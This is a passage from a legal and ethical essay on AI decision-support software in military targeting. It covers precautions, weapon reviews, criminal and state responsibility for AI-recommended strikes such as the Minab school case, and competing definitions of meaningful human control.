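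A mobile launcher is a harder case. If it will drive off in ten minutes, the enemy has set the deadline, but there may be no immediate danger to anyone. Ten minutes is enough time to watch the live video, look for civilians and question a surprising label. If the launcher is preparing to fire, waiting endangers the people it would fire at, which is a military consideration. If it is only leaving, waiting risks losing a target that the force may find again tomorrow. The commander cannot treat both situations as self-defence just because the software marks both as urgent.

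### Better tools and higher expectations

Because "feasible" means practically possible, a new tool can make more precautions feasible. A drone that can stay overhead for another hour allows a second look. After Minab, Palantir reportedly added a function to re-examine the intelligence behind a target. Once that function is available and works, a headquarters that switches it off to save time will find it harder to excuse an outdated database entry as an honest mistake.

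Trabucco and Larsen expect AI to increase the demand for certainty in targeting decisions. They think this could make some commanders so cautious that their legal advisers and analysts repeat each other's work. Others might rely too much on the software because they think its accuracy satisfies the law. The Protocol requires feasible precautions rather than certainty, so neither reaction follows from it.

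The higher standard has limits. The Protocol does not require an army to buy the best available software, and a commander whose only advanced drone is protecting troops elsewhere may be right not to move it. But an army that has bought software to save staff time can hardly claim that its staff have no time.

Suppose an analyst takes 120 minutes to prepare a target and 10 minutes to check it. In a 12-hour shift, the analyst can complete about five targets. Software then cuts the preparation to 5 minutes. The analyst can now complete either 48 targets with the same 10-minute check or 11 with a 60-minute check. The slower option still produces twice as many targets as before, with six times as much checking for each. Officers who choose 48 are deciding how to use the time the software saved, and they should have to justify that choice.

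### Must a person make the judgement?

Lawyers agree that the rules apply to attacks planned with software, but they disagree about whether a human must personally make the judgements in Article 57. Some think it is enough for the attack to meet the required standard, whatever tools were used.

Those who think a human must judge argue that "those who plan or decide" refers to people, and that only people can act in good faith. According to Blanchard and Bruun, governments and experts widely accept that humans must keep agency in targeting decisions, meaning that they can reasonably foresee and control what a weapon will do. Humans also cannot transfer responsibility for the legal decision to a machine. Blanchard and Bruun ask whether relying on probabilities may erode duties that depend on the circumstances of each attack. They also report an ICRC warning that decision-support software may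 weaken the judgement those duties require.

Opponents reply that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not specify who or what must do it. If software one day verifies targets and estimates harm better than people can, insisting on human judgement might lead to more civilian deaths. Opponents can also point to the long United Nations debate on autonomous weapons, where states have disagreed widely about whether existing law requires human involvement in selecting and attacking targets.

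The two sides would agree that many bad strikes are unlawful. If software mistakes a clinic for a depot and nobody looks at a recent image, the attack fails both tests, because no human judged the evidence and the analysis was poor. They disagree when the software is right. Suppose it estimates three civilian deaths and labels the strike proportionate, and the commander approves the strike without thinking about either. If a careful commander would have agreed with the software, those who look only at conduct and results could call the strike lawful, but those who require human judgement could not, because no person weighed the deaths against the military advantage.

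The wording favours the view that humans must make the final decisions, but it does not require a person to perform every step by hand. Counting vehicles and measuring the distance to a hospital are factual tasks, so engineers can test the software that does them against known answers. They cannot test proportionality judgements this way, because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit and there is no collection of past cases with undisputed right answers. A commander may reasonably use a tested estimate that three people will die, but accepting the software's assessment that three deaths are not excessive means handing over the proportionality judgement.

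Critics of this view could answer that officers also disagree about what is excessive, and that software might at least be consistent. Consistency would help if the standard were sound, but software could also apply a bad standard to every strike. The Protocol's words "expected" and "anticipated" make the most sense if someone holds those expectations and can explain them afterwards.

### Does decision-support software need a weapon review?

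Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This weapon review takes place before the first attack, so reviewers have time that commanders may later lack. The article clearly covers autonomous weapons, but whether it covers software that only advises a human depends on what counts as a "means or method".

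Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC argues decision-support software is a means of warfare if it is built into a weapon platform, and a method if it influences how forces use weapons. Under this view, Maven would very likely qualify, because it can propose targets and the forces to strike them. States have not settled the question, and the ICRC's view could also cover weather forecasts and ordinary maps, since they too influence how forces use weapons.

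Klaudia Klonowska, a legal scholar whose work Trabucco and Larsen discuss, proposes four criteria that could draw a narrower boundary. They are whether the software could make it harder for a state to obey the law of war, whether it is integral to military decisions, whether it gives a commander usable intelligence instead of merely presenting information, and whether its intended use contributes directly or indirectly to harm on the battlefield. A program that flags lorries as possible launchers and ranks them for attack would probably meet all four. A plain digital map would probably fail the third, even if a commander used it to plan a strike.

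Trabucco and Larsen think Klonowska overlooks the testing that armed forces already do when they buy such systems. Procurement officials would examine whether machine-learning software works reliably in its intended setting, and they could add a legal review designed for non-weapon AI. This might be more practical than arguing for years about the word "method". But they concede that software that skips a formal weapon review may receive less scrutiny for compliance with the law of war, and much of the procurement process is closed to the public.

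Ordinary acceptance tests can also miss the legal problem. Software may pass by labelling 95% of test images correctly, even though its screen hides the date of each database entry and its users have only a minute for each target. A useful review would examine whether a commander can still verify a target, recognise doubt and cancel an attack, given the people, procedures and pace of work that the armed force intends for the software.

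A single legal review is inadequate when software is updated, as in the reported replacement of Maven's language model. Article 36 covers "new" means and methods but doesn't define how much a program must change to count as new. Correcting a menu's spelling needs no legal review, but a new model or a lower nomination threshold could change which people and buildings the software proposes to the commander as targets. Even if a state decides that Article 36 doesn't apply, its commanders still have to verify those targets, and they can hardly do so reasonably if nobody tells them what has changed.

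## Who answers for an unlawful strike that AI recommended?

Software cannot stand trial. If a strike it recommended breaks the law of war, the people who ordered or carried out the attack may have to answer for it, and so may a superior who failed to prevent or punish their crimes. The state can also be responsible, whether or not a court convicts anyone. These three forms of responsibility differ most in the mental element, which is what a person must have known or intended.

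The criminal rules come mainly from Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The wording below follows the University of Minnesota's copy of the Protocol and the university's *General Principles of Criminal Law*, which reproduces part of the Rome Statute.

| Who answers | Required state of mind | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person who ordered or carried out the attack | Intent and knowledge | Rome Statute, Articles 25 and 30 |
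| Person who committed a grave breach, such as attacking civilians | Acted "wilfully" | Protocol, Article 85 |
| Military commander whose forces commit crimes | Knew, or "should have known" in the circumstances | Rome Statute, Article 28 |
| Civilian superior whose subordinates commit crimes | Knew, or consciously disregarded clear information | Rome Statute, Article 28 |
| Superior whose subordinate breaches the Protocol | Knew, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion | Protocol, Article 86 |
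| The state | None in general | Protocol, Article 91, and customary law |

Under Article 30, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events", so carelessness is not enough. Article 32 excuses people who make a mistake of fact if it means they lacked the required intent or knowledge, even if the mistake was unreasonable.

Recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk, is a harder case because courts have differed on whether it is enough for guilt. The tribunal that convicted Stanislav Galić read "wilfully" to include recklessness but not mere negligence. At the ICC, judges in the case of Thomas Lubanga first read something close to recklessness into Article 30, but other judges later rejected that reading in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba. Both men were Congolese militia leaders.

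Superiors can be guilty without wanting a crime to happen, but only if someone under their command committed one. Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches, and ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* treats superiors' responsibility for failing to act as customary law. The Rome Statute's "should have known" test is stricter than the Protocol's. According to an International Criminal Court document, the diplomats who negotiated the Protocol had abandoned that phrase.

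State responsibility requires only that the conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations, according to the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. What soldiers do in their official role counts as the state's conduct, even if they disobeyed instructions. The ICRC calls states "strictly responsible" for the acts of their armed forces. But a state is not liable for every civilian death. If its forces take every feasible precaution and the enemy still deceives them, the state has not breached the duty to verify.

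### A clinic in an old database

In a hypothetical case, a military database lists a building as a militia depot, although it became a clinic six years ago. Software recommends the building as a target. A reviewer accepts the entry without opening a recent image, and the commander orders a strike that kills 12 patients.

The reviewer and the commander meant to destroy that building, but both believed it was a depot. Under Articles 30 and 32, neither is guilty of intentionally attacking civilians, however careless they were. The case would be very different if the reviewer had seen patients entering and passed the nomination anyway. A reviewer who dismissed an alert about the entry's age falls between the two, and the outcome could depend on whether the court accepts recklessness as enough for guilt.

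A general in charge of the headquarters probably avoids criminal liability too, even if he knew that his staff rarely looked at recent images. The "should have known" standard concerns a superior's knowledge of other people's crimes, not negligence in general. If the staff were merely negligent, there may be no crime for the general to have known about.

The state has a much weaker defence. Its staff could have looked at a recent image, so it failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and it may owe compensation under Article 91.

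### A weakness that nobody passed on

An army's test unit finds that its classifier often labels drilling rigs as missile launchers when their masts are folded. The officer in charge leaves this out of the handbook to meet a delivery date, and tells a commander that the software passed its tests. Months later, with no clear video and only minutes to act, the commander orders a strike on a drilling rig and kills people queuing for water.

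The commander has a good defence, because he relied on false assurances and could not easily check them. The test officer knew of the weakness but did not order an attack. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers those who assist a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, but the officer's purpose was to meet a deadline. Because the commander made an honest mistake, there was also no crime for the officer to assist.

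The state cannot rely so easily on the commander's ignorance, because the test officer also acted on its behalf. Its lawyers could argue that the duty to verify binds only "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which may not include a test officer. But the broader duty of constant care would still apply, and passing a known warning to the software's users is a highly feasible precaution.

If a supplier's engineer had hidden the weakness instead, the state might not be responsible for the engineer's conduct. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a private person's conduct counts as the state's if, for example, the person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A supplier that deceives the state probably does neither. The state would still have to answer for its own testing.

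### Forty approvals without review

Suppose a commander approves 40 AI target nominations in ten minutes without opening a file. He knows that his staff have not checked them and that about one in ten is false. Four of the strikes hit civilians' homes.

If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 nominations are correct is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. A prosecutor could argue that the commander was almost certain the batch would include civilians, and therefore knew this would happen in the ordinary course of events. His lawyer would answer that each target was 90% likely to be lawful, and that the commander did not know any particular target was civilian. Article 30 does not specify whether a court should consider the strikes separately or together. If recklessness is enough, the prosecution has a much stronger case, because the commander knew the risk and had an easy way to reduce it.

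If these approvals were crimes, his superior may also be liable. If a general had received logs of the ten-minute sessions and reports of strikes on the wrong homes, that information could satisfy Article 86. If the general never asked for such records, a prosecutor would have a better argument under the "should have known" standard in Article 28. Reviewers who passed the nominations under orders cannot rely on those orders if they knew the orders were unlawful or if the orders were manifestly unlawful. The state is responsible in any case, because nobody verified the targets.

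### Careless mistakes and the Minab inquiries

These cases leave a wide range of attacks that break the law of war without anyone committing an international crime. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* says that commanders may likewise violate their duties without committing a war crime as the ICC defines it. There is a reasonable case for this limit, since an officer who makes an honest mistake under fire is very different from one who bombs a clinic on purpose.

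National military law can reach further. The United States, for example, can punish negligent dereliction of duty. After a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 personnel but brought no criminal charges, on the ground that nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The same reasoning would protect staff who trusted a false label from an AI system from criminal charges, although AI did not cause the Kunduz attack.

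The strike on the school in Minab raises the question of when carelessness becomes recklessness. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the reported findings showed a violation that was more than "a blameless mistake". It asked investigators to establish whether anyone had acted deliberately or recklessly, and what they knew or should have known about the school.

In September, the UN fact-finding mission concluded that the US had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission reported that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. It also found that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war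 crimes in Iran strikes*, which makes a stray missile unlikely.

This finding is serious, but it does not establish anyone's criminal guilt. The mission used a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", and its report is not legally binding. The report also attributed awareness of the risk to the United States as a whole, whereas a criminal court would have to decide which individuals were aware of it. The officers who approved the strike may not have known about the changes at the site that the analyst noted in 2019. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that the strike resulted from an accumulation of smaller decisions, not one catastrophic decision. If they are right, it may be hard to prove that any one person had the necessary knowledge.

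A trial at the ICC is also unlikely. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute, so the court could hear the case only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the US has a veto, referred it. Published accounts of the inquiries mention no criminal charges. In March more than 40 US senators asked the Pentagon whether staff had used AI tools in the targeting. By July they had received no substantive answer, according to the Truthout opinion article *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026).

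State responsibility is easier to establish, but victims may get little from it. Human Rights Watch says a responsible government owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. But according to the ICRC, the traditional rules do not give individual victims a right to compensation. Iran could make a claim on behalf of the families, but it would need a court with jurisdiction or a US government willing to pay.

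### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that some machines could create a deeper problem, in which nobody deserves the blame. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, and he considered three candidates for that responsibility.

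Sparrow concluded that using weapons that learn and choose their own targets would be unethical, because no one could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful strike. The programmers cannot predict everything such a machine will do, and they may have warned the military that it could choose wrongly. The commander who sent the aircraft did not choose its target and could not control the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer.

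The most direct reply is that a human chose to deploy the machine. Someone who releases a weapon knowing that it may attack the wrong people has chosen to expose them to that risk. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought it unfair to blame a commander for the machine's decisions. His objection is weaker if the commander knew the error rate and could have used something safer, and stronger in the drilling rig case, where the commander had no warning of the weakness.

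Others point out that commanders already answer for tools and subordinates they cannot fully predict. Artillery officers do not know exactly where each shell will land, but they know the usual spread and must allow for it. Commanders can use a classifier's error rate in the same way, but only in conditions like those in which engineers tested it. The comparison with subordinates is weaker because software cannot commit a crime for which its commander would be liable under Article 28, whereas a soldier who murders a prisoner can stand trial alongside the officer who ignored it.

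States could also fill the gap by law. A parliament could promise compensation for every mistaken strike without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. It could also make it an offence to approve a strike negligently, and exclude officers who had no reasonable chance to check. These terms would answer an objection Sparrow could fairly raise, that a statute cannot make an innocent person blameworthy.

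Sparrow's argument seems weaker for software that only advises than for autonomous weapons, because a person approves each attack. In all three invented cases, people did something wrong that they could have avoided. The larger problem is that each person's fault may be too small for a criminal court, even when the combined result is a destroyed clinic.

### When the nearest human takes the blame

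Having a human approve each strike also makes that person an obvious one to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technical system, even though the operator may have had little control over it.

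One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft that normally flew itself. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only them leaves out the design and training that put them in that position.

An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes an officer who could end up in a similar position. An allied force's model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The officer has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds to advise. The officer did not build or review the model and cannot fully audit it. The strike goes well in the story, but if it had killed a family, the officer's name would be on the approval, while the people who chose the model and the deadline would be much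 harder to identify.

Some operators are still rightly blamed. The commander who approved 40 nominations without opening a file had more time and chose not to use it. Responsibility should depend on what each person could have known and changed. It may fall on the reviewer, or on the senior officer who gave that reviewer only a minute per target. "Human error" is too vague a finding because it could describe either of them.

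### Developers and procurement officials

Developers can affect thousands of strikes, but international criminal law rarely applies to them. The ICC can try only individuals, so it cannot prosecute a company. An engineer who adjusts software to help a force find civilians to kill could be guilty of assisting the crime. Article 25 of the Rome Statute also covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime knowing that the group intends to commit it. An engineer who merely builds a poor classifier is not liable on either ground.

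Civil lawsuits face obstacles too. Since *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a US Supreme Court case about a military helicopter, contractors have had a defence against claims over faulty designs. It applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. A company that hid its classifier's trouble with drilling rigs would fail the last condition, although foreign victims of a wartime strike would face other barriers.

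Procurement officials act for the state, so the state can be responsible for their conduct, and their superiors can discipline them for accepting software without proper tests. Procurement officials also decide what suppliers must disclose and who has to check the age of the data. Some Centcom staff seem to have misunderstood who had to make that check when they relied on Maven to flag stale intelligence. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but that users of such tools often expect something different from what the contract says. A procurement official can correct those expectations before the software is used.

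### What an investigator needs to see

To divide the blame fairly, an investigator has to reconstruct what each person knew at the time. The Cove article proposes that units record the model, its confidence score, the checks staff made and any doubts about the training data. Those records would help, but they mostly concern the recommendation. An investigator would also need evidence about the people who tested the software and those who set the pace of targeting.

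| Question | Useful records | Whose conduct they bear on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did the software recommend this target? | Model version, score and nomination threshold | Developers and the officer who set the threshold |
| How old was the evidence? | Source and date of each database entry, with later corrections | Intelligence staff |
| Who knew of the weakness? | Test results and the names of those who received them | Developers, test staff and procurement officials |
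| What could the reviewer see? | A copy of the screen, files opened, time spent and alerts dismissed | Reviewer and commander |
| Why was there so little time? | Staffing, target quotas and orders about pace | Senior officers and political leaders |

Even a good log may show only that a reviewer kept a video open for five minutes, not that they watched it. If the only surviving record is the name of the person who approved the strike, investigators will start with that person and may get no further. In the Minab case, the analyst's note can help show that the US military already had information about the changes, even if the people who approved the strike never saw it.

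## What does meaningful human control mean?

An investigator can use logs to find out how long a commander spent on a target nomination, but not whether that was long enough for meaningful human control. Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much that standard requires.

The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article on weapon reviews. The group's policy paper *Killer Robots* (April 2013) responded to a British government promise that weapons would always remain under human control. The group welcomed the promise but thought it too weak, because someone sets a few limits for every weapon's mission, and in that sense even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control. British military doctrine had also claimed that it would be "only a small technical step" to let a drone fire on the evidence of its own sensors, and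 that this could be lawful.

The group therefore called for meaningful human control over each individual attack, with three minimum requirements. Operators and planners need information about the target area, the weapon's likely effects and the reason for suggesting each target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must also answer for the outcome. The paper was about autonomous weapons, but a commander equally needs to know why a lorry is on a target list from Maven.

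Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (November 2013) added an example that later writers have repeated. Someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, is in the loop but has no meaningful control. Article 36 (2014) updated this memo for a United Nations meeting. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) treats the updated version as the first influential use of the phrase.

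Article 36 (2016) later expanded the list. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its users need accurate information about their aim, the technology and the surroundings. A person must judge and act in time, and have some means of intervening later. The people who produce and maintain the technology must be accountable, as well as the commander.

### How much time does control take?

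The early definitions differ most on time. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, set strict conditions (quoted in Crootof). These require a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, "sufficient time for deliberation" about the target and the likely harm, and a way to abort the attack quickly.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) proposed three requirements. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. They must also know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Designers must build and test the weapon, and instructors must train its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively. Horowitz and Scharre did not require that operators have any particular amount of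 time to decide.

Horowitz and Scharre argued that any usable definition had to fit the way armed forces already fight. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft too far away to see, relying entirely on sensors and computers, and they count this as meaningful control. The example supports those who defend fast approvals, but the pilot is deciding about one aircraft after long training. A commander with a list of buildings has to consider many places, each with its own neighbours.

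Horowitz and Scharre also found two views of what the concept is for. Some people treat it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that humans can comply with existing law. Others want a separate rule, under which an attack could meet every existing requirement and still be unlawful because no human had meaningful control. A commander who approves an error-free target list without checking it would break this rule. Under the first view, the approval is a problem only if existing law requires a human to make the judgement, and lawyers disagree about whether it does. CNAS (2015), the Washington think tank where both men worked, told diplomats that the three conditions helped explain control over existing weapons, but left open whether states should adopt the concept.

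### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more abstract account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action when it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for systems made up of people and machines.

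They called one condition tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. One such reason is that soldiers should not kill people queuing for water. If such people appear beside a lorry nominated as a target, a system that tracks this reason will drop the nomination or at least send it back for review. A classifier that examines only the box around the lorry cannot detect them, so the whole system meets the condition only if a reviewer or another program watches the surroundings.

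The other condition, tracing, requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. In the earlier case of the classifier whose weakness nobody passed on, the test officer understood the software but the commander did not, so tracing may lead to someone who never approved a strike.

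This account explains why a person can be present at every approval and still lack control. It also allows for control without a human approving each action, if the system reliably responds to the relevant reasons. But much depends on which reasons count as relevant. Software that produces longer target lists because a general wants them is also responding to a human reason, so someone still has to decide whose reasons count. Engineers would then need a way to test whether the software responds to those reasons.

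### Control over software that only advises

Most of these definitions were meant for weapons that might attack without a human decision. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) applies the idea to decision-support software. It starts from a 2021 ICRC position on autonomous weapons, under which people must be able to assess whether a weapon will attack only legitimate targets, and to intervene if necessary.

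In their version for decision support, people must be able to assess whether the software's claimed detections are true, judge its recommendations carefully, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter out bad advice. The main reason is that a human should be a fail-safe who catches errors the software cannot. A commander who has the right to refuse but no realistic chance of noticing an error cannot do that.

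Amoroso and colleagues develop the argument through two scenarios. In the first, a nuclear power uses AI to detect missile launches. A missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, so supporters hope that faster detection will give leaders more time to decide. But even a very accurate system may occasionally give a false alarm, which could start a nuclear war. Staff would have to check each warning, which is hard when nobody can see how the software reached it and it can make mistakes that no human would. If AI gave the warning three minutes sooner but checking it took five minutes longer, leaders would have two minutes less to decide.

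These figures are invented, and Amoroso and colleagues offer no measurements of their own. Staff also have to check warnings from existing radars and satellites, so AI would leave leaders with less time only if the extra time needed to check its warnings exceeded the time saved by faster detection. The argument gives good reasons to suspect this would happen but does not show it.

Their second scenario is the reported use of the Gospel and Lavender in Gaza, where time was short because superiors expected staff to keep up with the software. Staff also had a personal reason to accept its recommendations, since they might be blamed for wrongly overriding it but could blame the AI if they followed bad advice.

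Amoroso and colleagues conclude that this use of AI broke the rule on precautions, which is a firm conclusion to draw from press reports based largely on anonymous officers. But their distinction between the two kinds of time shortage does not depend on what happened in Gaza. A lack of time can undermine control in both cases. No one can slow the missile in the nuclear case, but the shortage in the Gaza case came from commanders' own orders, and they could have restored control by asking for fewer targets.

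Competition makes this distinction less clear. If one army chooses to attack within two minutes of finding a target, its enemy may have only two minutes to respond. Each side can then truthfully say that the other set the pace.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives a much looser definition. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, regards control over a system as generally meaningful if a human can "understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise that control as designers and testers, operators, or supervisors. In his view, less human involvement in one role requires more in another.

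### Twelve correct labels in 36 seconds

In a hypothetical case, software gives a commander a list of 12 targets labeled as missile launchers, and every label is correct. The commander approves the whole list in 36 seconds, or three seconds each, without opening a file. The software did well in tests and the commander has trained on it, but nobody has checked this list.

| Definition | Is the commander in control? | Why |
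| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 36, 2013 | No | The commander acted and can answer for the result, but had no information about who was near each launcher |
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control | No | There was no time to deliberate and no awareness of the target areas |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Probably not | The testing and training help, and speed alone is no obstacle, but the commander knew too little to judge whether each strike was lawful |
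| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Depends on the rest of the system | The system must respond if civilians move close to a launcher, and someone must understand the system and be answerable for its effects |
| Amoroso and colleagues | No | The commander could not have noticed a false label or evaluated the effects of the strikes |
| DiNapoli | Possibly | The approval adds almost nothing, but control during testing and supervision might make up for it |

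The labels are correct, but control also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. If a bus full of evacuees had stopped beside the seventh launcher, the launcher's label would still have been correct and the commander would still have approved the strike, even though it might have been disproportionate. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, another part of the system could have caught the problem, such as a drone crew with orders to call off the strike if civilians came close. Amoroso and colleagues would still object that the commander had not acted as a fail-safe.

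All 12 targets were launchers, so nothing went wrong with this list. But if one label in every 100 is false and the errors are independent, a list of 12 has about an 11% chance of containing at least one false label, and the commander's 36-second approval does nothing to reduce that chance.

The commander may also have more control than the 36 seconds suggest. If the commander had spent an hour that morning reviewing recent video of each launcher with a legal adviser, the 36 seconds would only be the time it took to sign, and most of these definitions could count the approval as control. However, Article 36 points out that information about the surroundings becomes less accurate with time. By the afternoon, a launcher may have moved into a village, so the morning's review would no longer be enough.

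### Is the phrase too vague to enforce?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that, without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" might become merely a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Several states called it "too vague, subjective and unclear" at a United Nations meeting in 2015. Crootof describes how three states could all support the phrase and mean different things by it. One might require a human to approve every action, another might require only that a human can veto, and the third might consider programming the weapon to be sufficient control.

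States that accept the conditions in Horowitz and Scharre's definition could still disagree about what counts as "informed", "sufficient" or "properly trained". They may also disagree about what humans should control. UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, observed that Article 36 had specified "individual attacks" but that others soon dropped those words. Without them, "meaningful human control" could refer to control over a whole weapon system, or only over critical functions such as selecting targets.

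If 12 launchers on a target list count as 12 attacks, the commander must judge each one separately, but if they count as one attack, a single judgement might be enough. The advocacy group Article 36 accepts that an attack can include several targets, but fears that armed forces will define "attack" so broadly that one decision covers a large operation. An operation can look acceptable as a whole and still include strikes that would be unlawful on their own.

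The group answers the charge of vagueness by arguing that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would need just as much definition. It chose "meaningful" to mark a threshold that states still had to work out. Crootof adds that states often find it easier to agree on a vague principle first and settle its content later. The law professor Charlie Trumbull, quoted by DiNapoli, points out that the law of war already relies on vague terms such as "feasible precautions".

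This comparison is fair, but it favours the older terms. States have spent decades clarifying what "feasible" means through declarations, military manuals and practice. They have done much less of this for meaningful human control, so a commander cannot look up how others have applied it. A more specific test could help, such as the one Cook recommends in *Taming Killer Robots*, which assesses time, geography and discernment. Investigators can measure how long a weapon operates and over what area, but discernment is much harder to measure.

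A vague rule can still settle extreme cases. Crootof thinks there is little doubt that a trained, informed person who monitors and approves every action is in control, and that an uninformed person who presses a button at every red light is not. A state could forbid the second arrangement without deciding every case in between. She would also rule out any interpretation of "meaningful human control" that weakens the existing protections of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Human approval is not always safer, and she argues that waiting for it before every action in cyber defence would be dangerous.

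### Who has control in an organisation?

Another objection is that the definitions locate control in the wrong place. The commander with the list of launchers did not choose the training images, set the threshold for nominations or decide how many targets the headquarters should attack each day. Crootof observes that a commander who writes the rules of engagement, one who orders an attack and the person who carries it out have different kinds of control.

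Bode goes further and prefers the term human agency, the capacity to make choices and act. She argues that when people work with AI, agency is distributed between humans and machines and emerges from how they interact. Software that searches huge amounts of data gives analysts new abilities but leaves out context they need to understand people's behaviour. A staff may therefore lose some agency through many small changes in its routines, without anyone deciding to hand a decision over to the software.

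This describes a targeting staff well, but it is less useful for deciding who should have stopped a strike. If 30 people each have a little control, each may assume that another will object. Article 36 accepts that information can come from many people and machines, but insists that it must come together where someone can make an informed judgement. An organisation can spread control among its staff and still meet this requirement. A headquarters could name the person who has to make that judgement, whether or not it is the commander, and give them enough time.

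DiNapoli uses the organisation to answer critics who think human control is already impossible because machines process far more data than people can check. He replies that a conductor can control an orchestra without playing every instrument. The comparison only partly works, because a conductor can hear a wrong note, whereas a commander may see nothing unusual in a false label and need someone or something else to reveal the mistake.

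### What does the "loop" hide?

DiNapoli also wants the Pentagon to stop judging AI by whether a human is in or on the loop, partly because the answer depends on what the loop covers. If it covers driving the car, a driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, is in the loop. If it covers only keeping a safe distance, the driver is on the loop, supervising the system that does this. Likewise, a commander is in the loop for approving a strike but may be outside the loop for classifying a lorry as a launcher.

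The phrase "human in the loop" sets no standard for what the human does. An operator of C-RAM, a US Army gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, may have to confirm the target but has very little time to react. An operator who understands the threat and one who confirms every target by reflex would both count as humans in the loop.

His third complaint is that the loop draws attention to the last person in the process and away from those who designed it. In 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. One news outlet reported that nobody responsible for developing or installing the system had faced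 any known consequences.

Finally, DiNapoli complains that thinking in terms of a loop means starting with the machine and then deciding where to put the human, when people should be directing the machine from the start.

The loop is still a useful way to describe what a weapon does if nobody acts, and DiNapoli himself accepts that the term may suit single, isolated decisions. The term becomes misleading when people treat a human's place in the loop as proof that a human chose the target.

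His alternative also has a weakness. It allows control in one role to make up for its absence in another, so an army could claim that good testing excuses a careless approval. He argues that humans can control C-RAM even in its fully automatic mode, because engineers decided in advance what counts as a threat. This is plausible for an incoming shell, which looks much the same everywhere, but much less so for a lorry beside a clinic, because no engineer could have weighed the harm to the patients there that day.

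### Judgement or control?

The main rival phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from United States policy. Human Rights Watch reports that the Pentagon deleted several references to "control" in the 2023 version of that policy. An official explained that the word had raised questions about its meaning and how it differed from judgment. DiNapoli notes that a 2018 American paper repeatedly referred to "manual control", as though control meant physically steering the weapon.

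There is a reasonable case for preferring "judgment". Nobody can steer an ordinary artillery shell after firing it, but the officer who ordered the shot may have judged the target carefully. In the fire-button example, someone has physical control but exercises no judgment. "Appropriate" also allows the standard to vary, so that a crew under rocket fire can decide faster than staff planning a strike for next week. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous control is human control* makes a similar point about control, arguing that an attacker may sometimes meet legal duties by relying on an autonomous weapon, while other cases may need much more direct human involvement.

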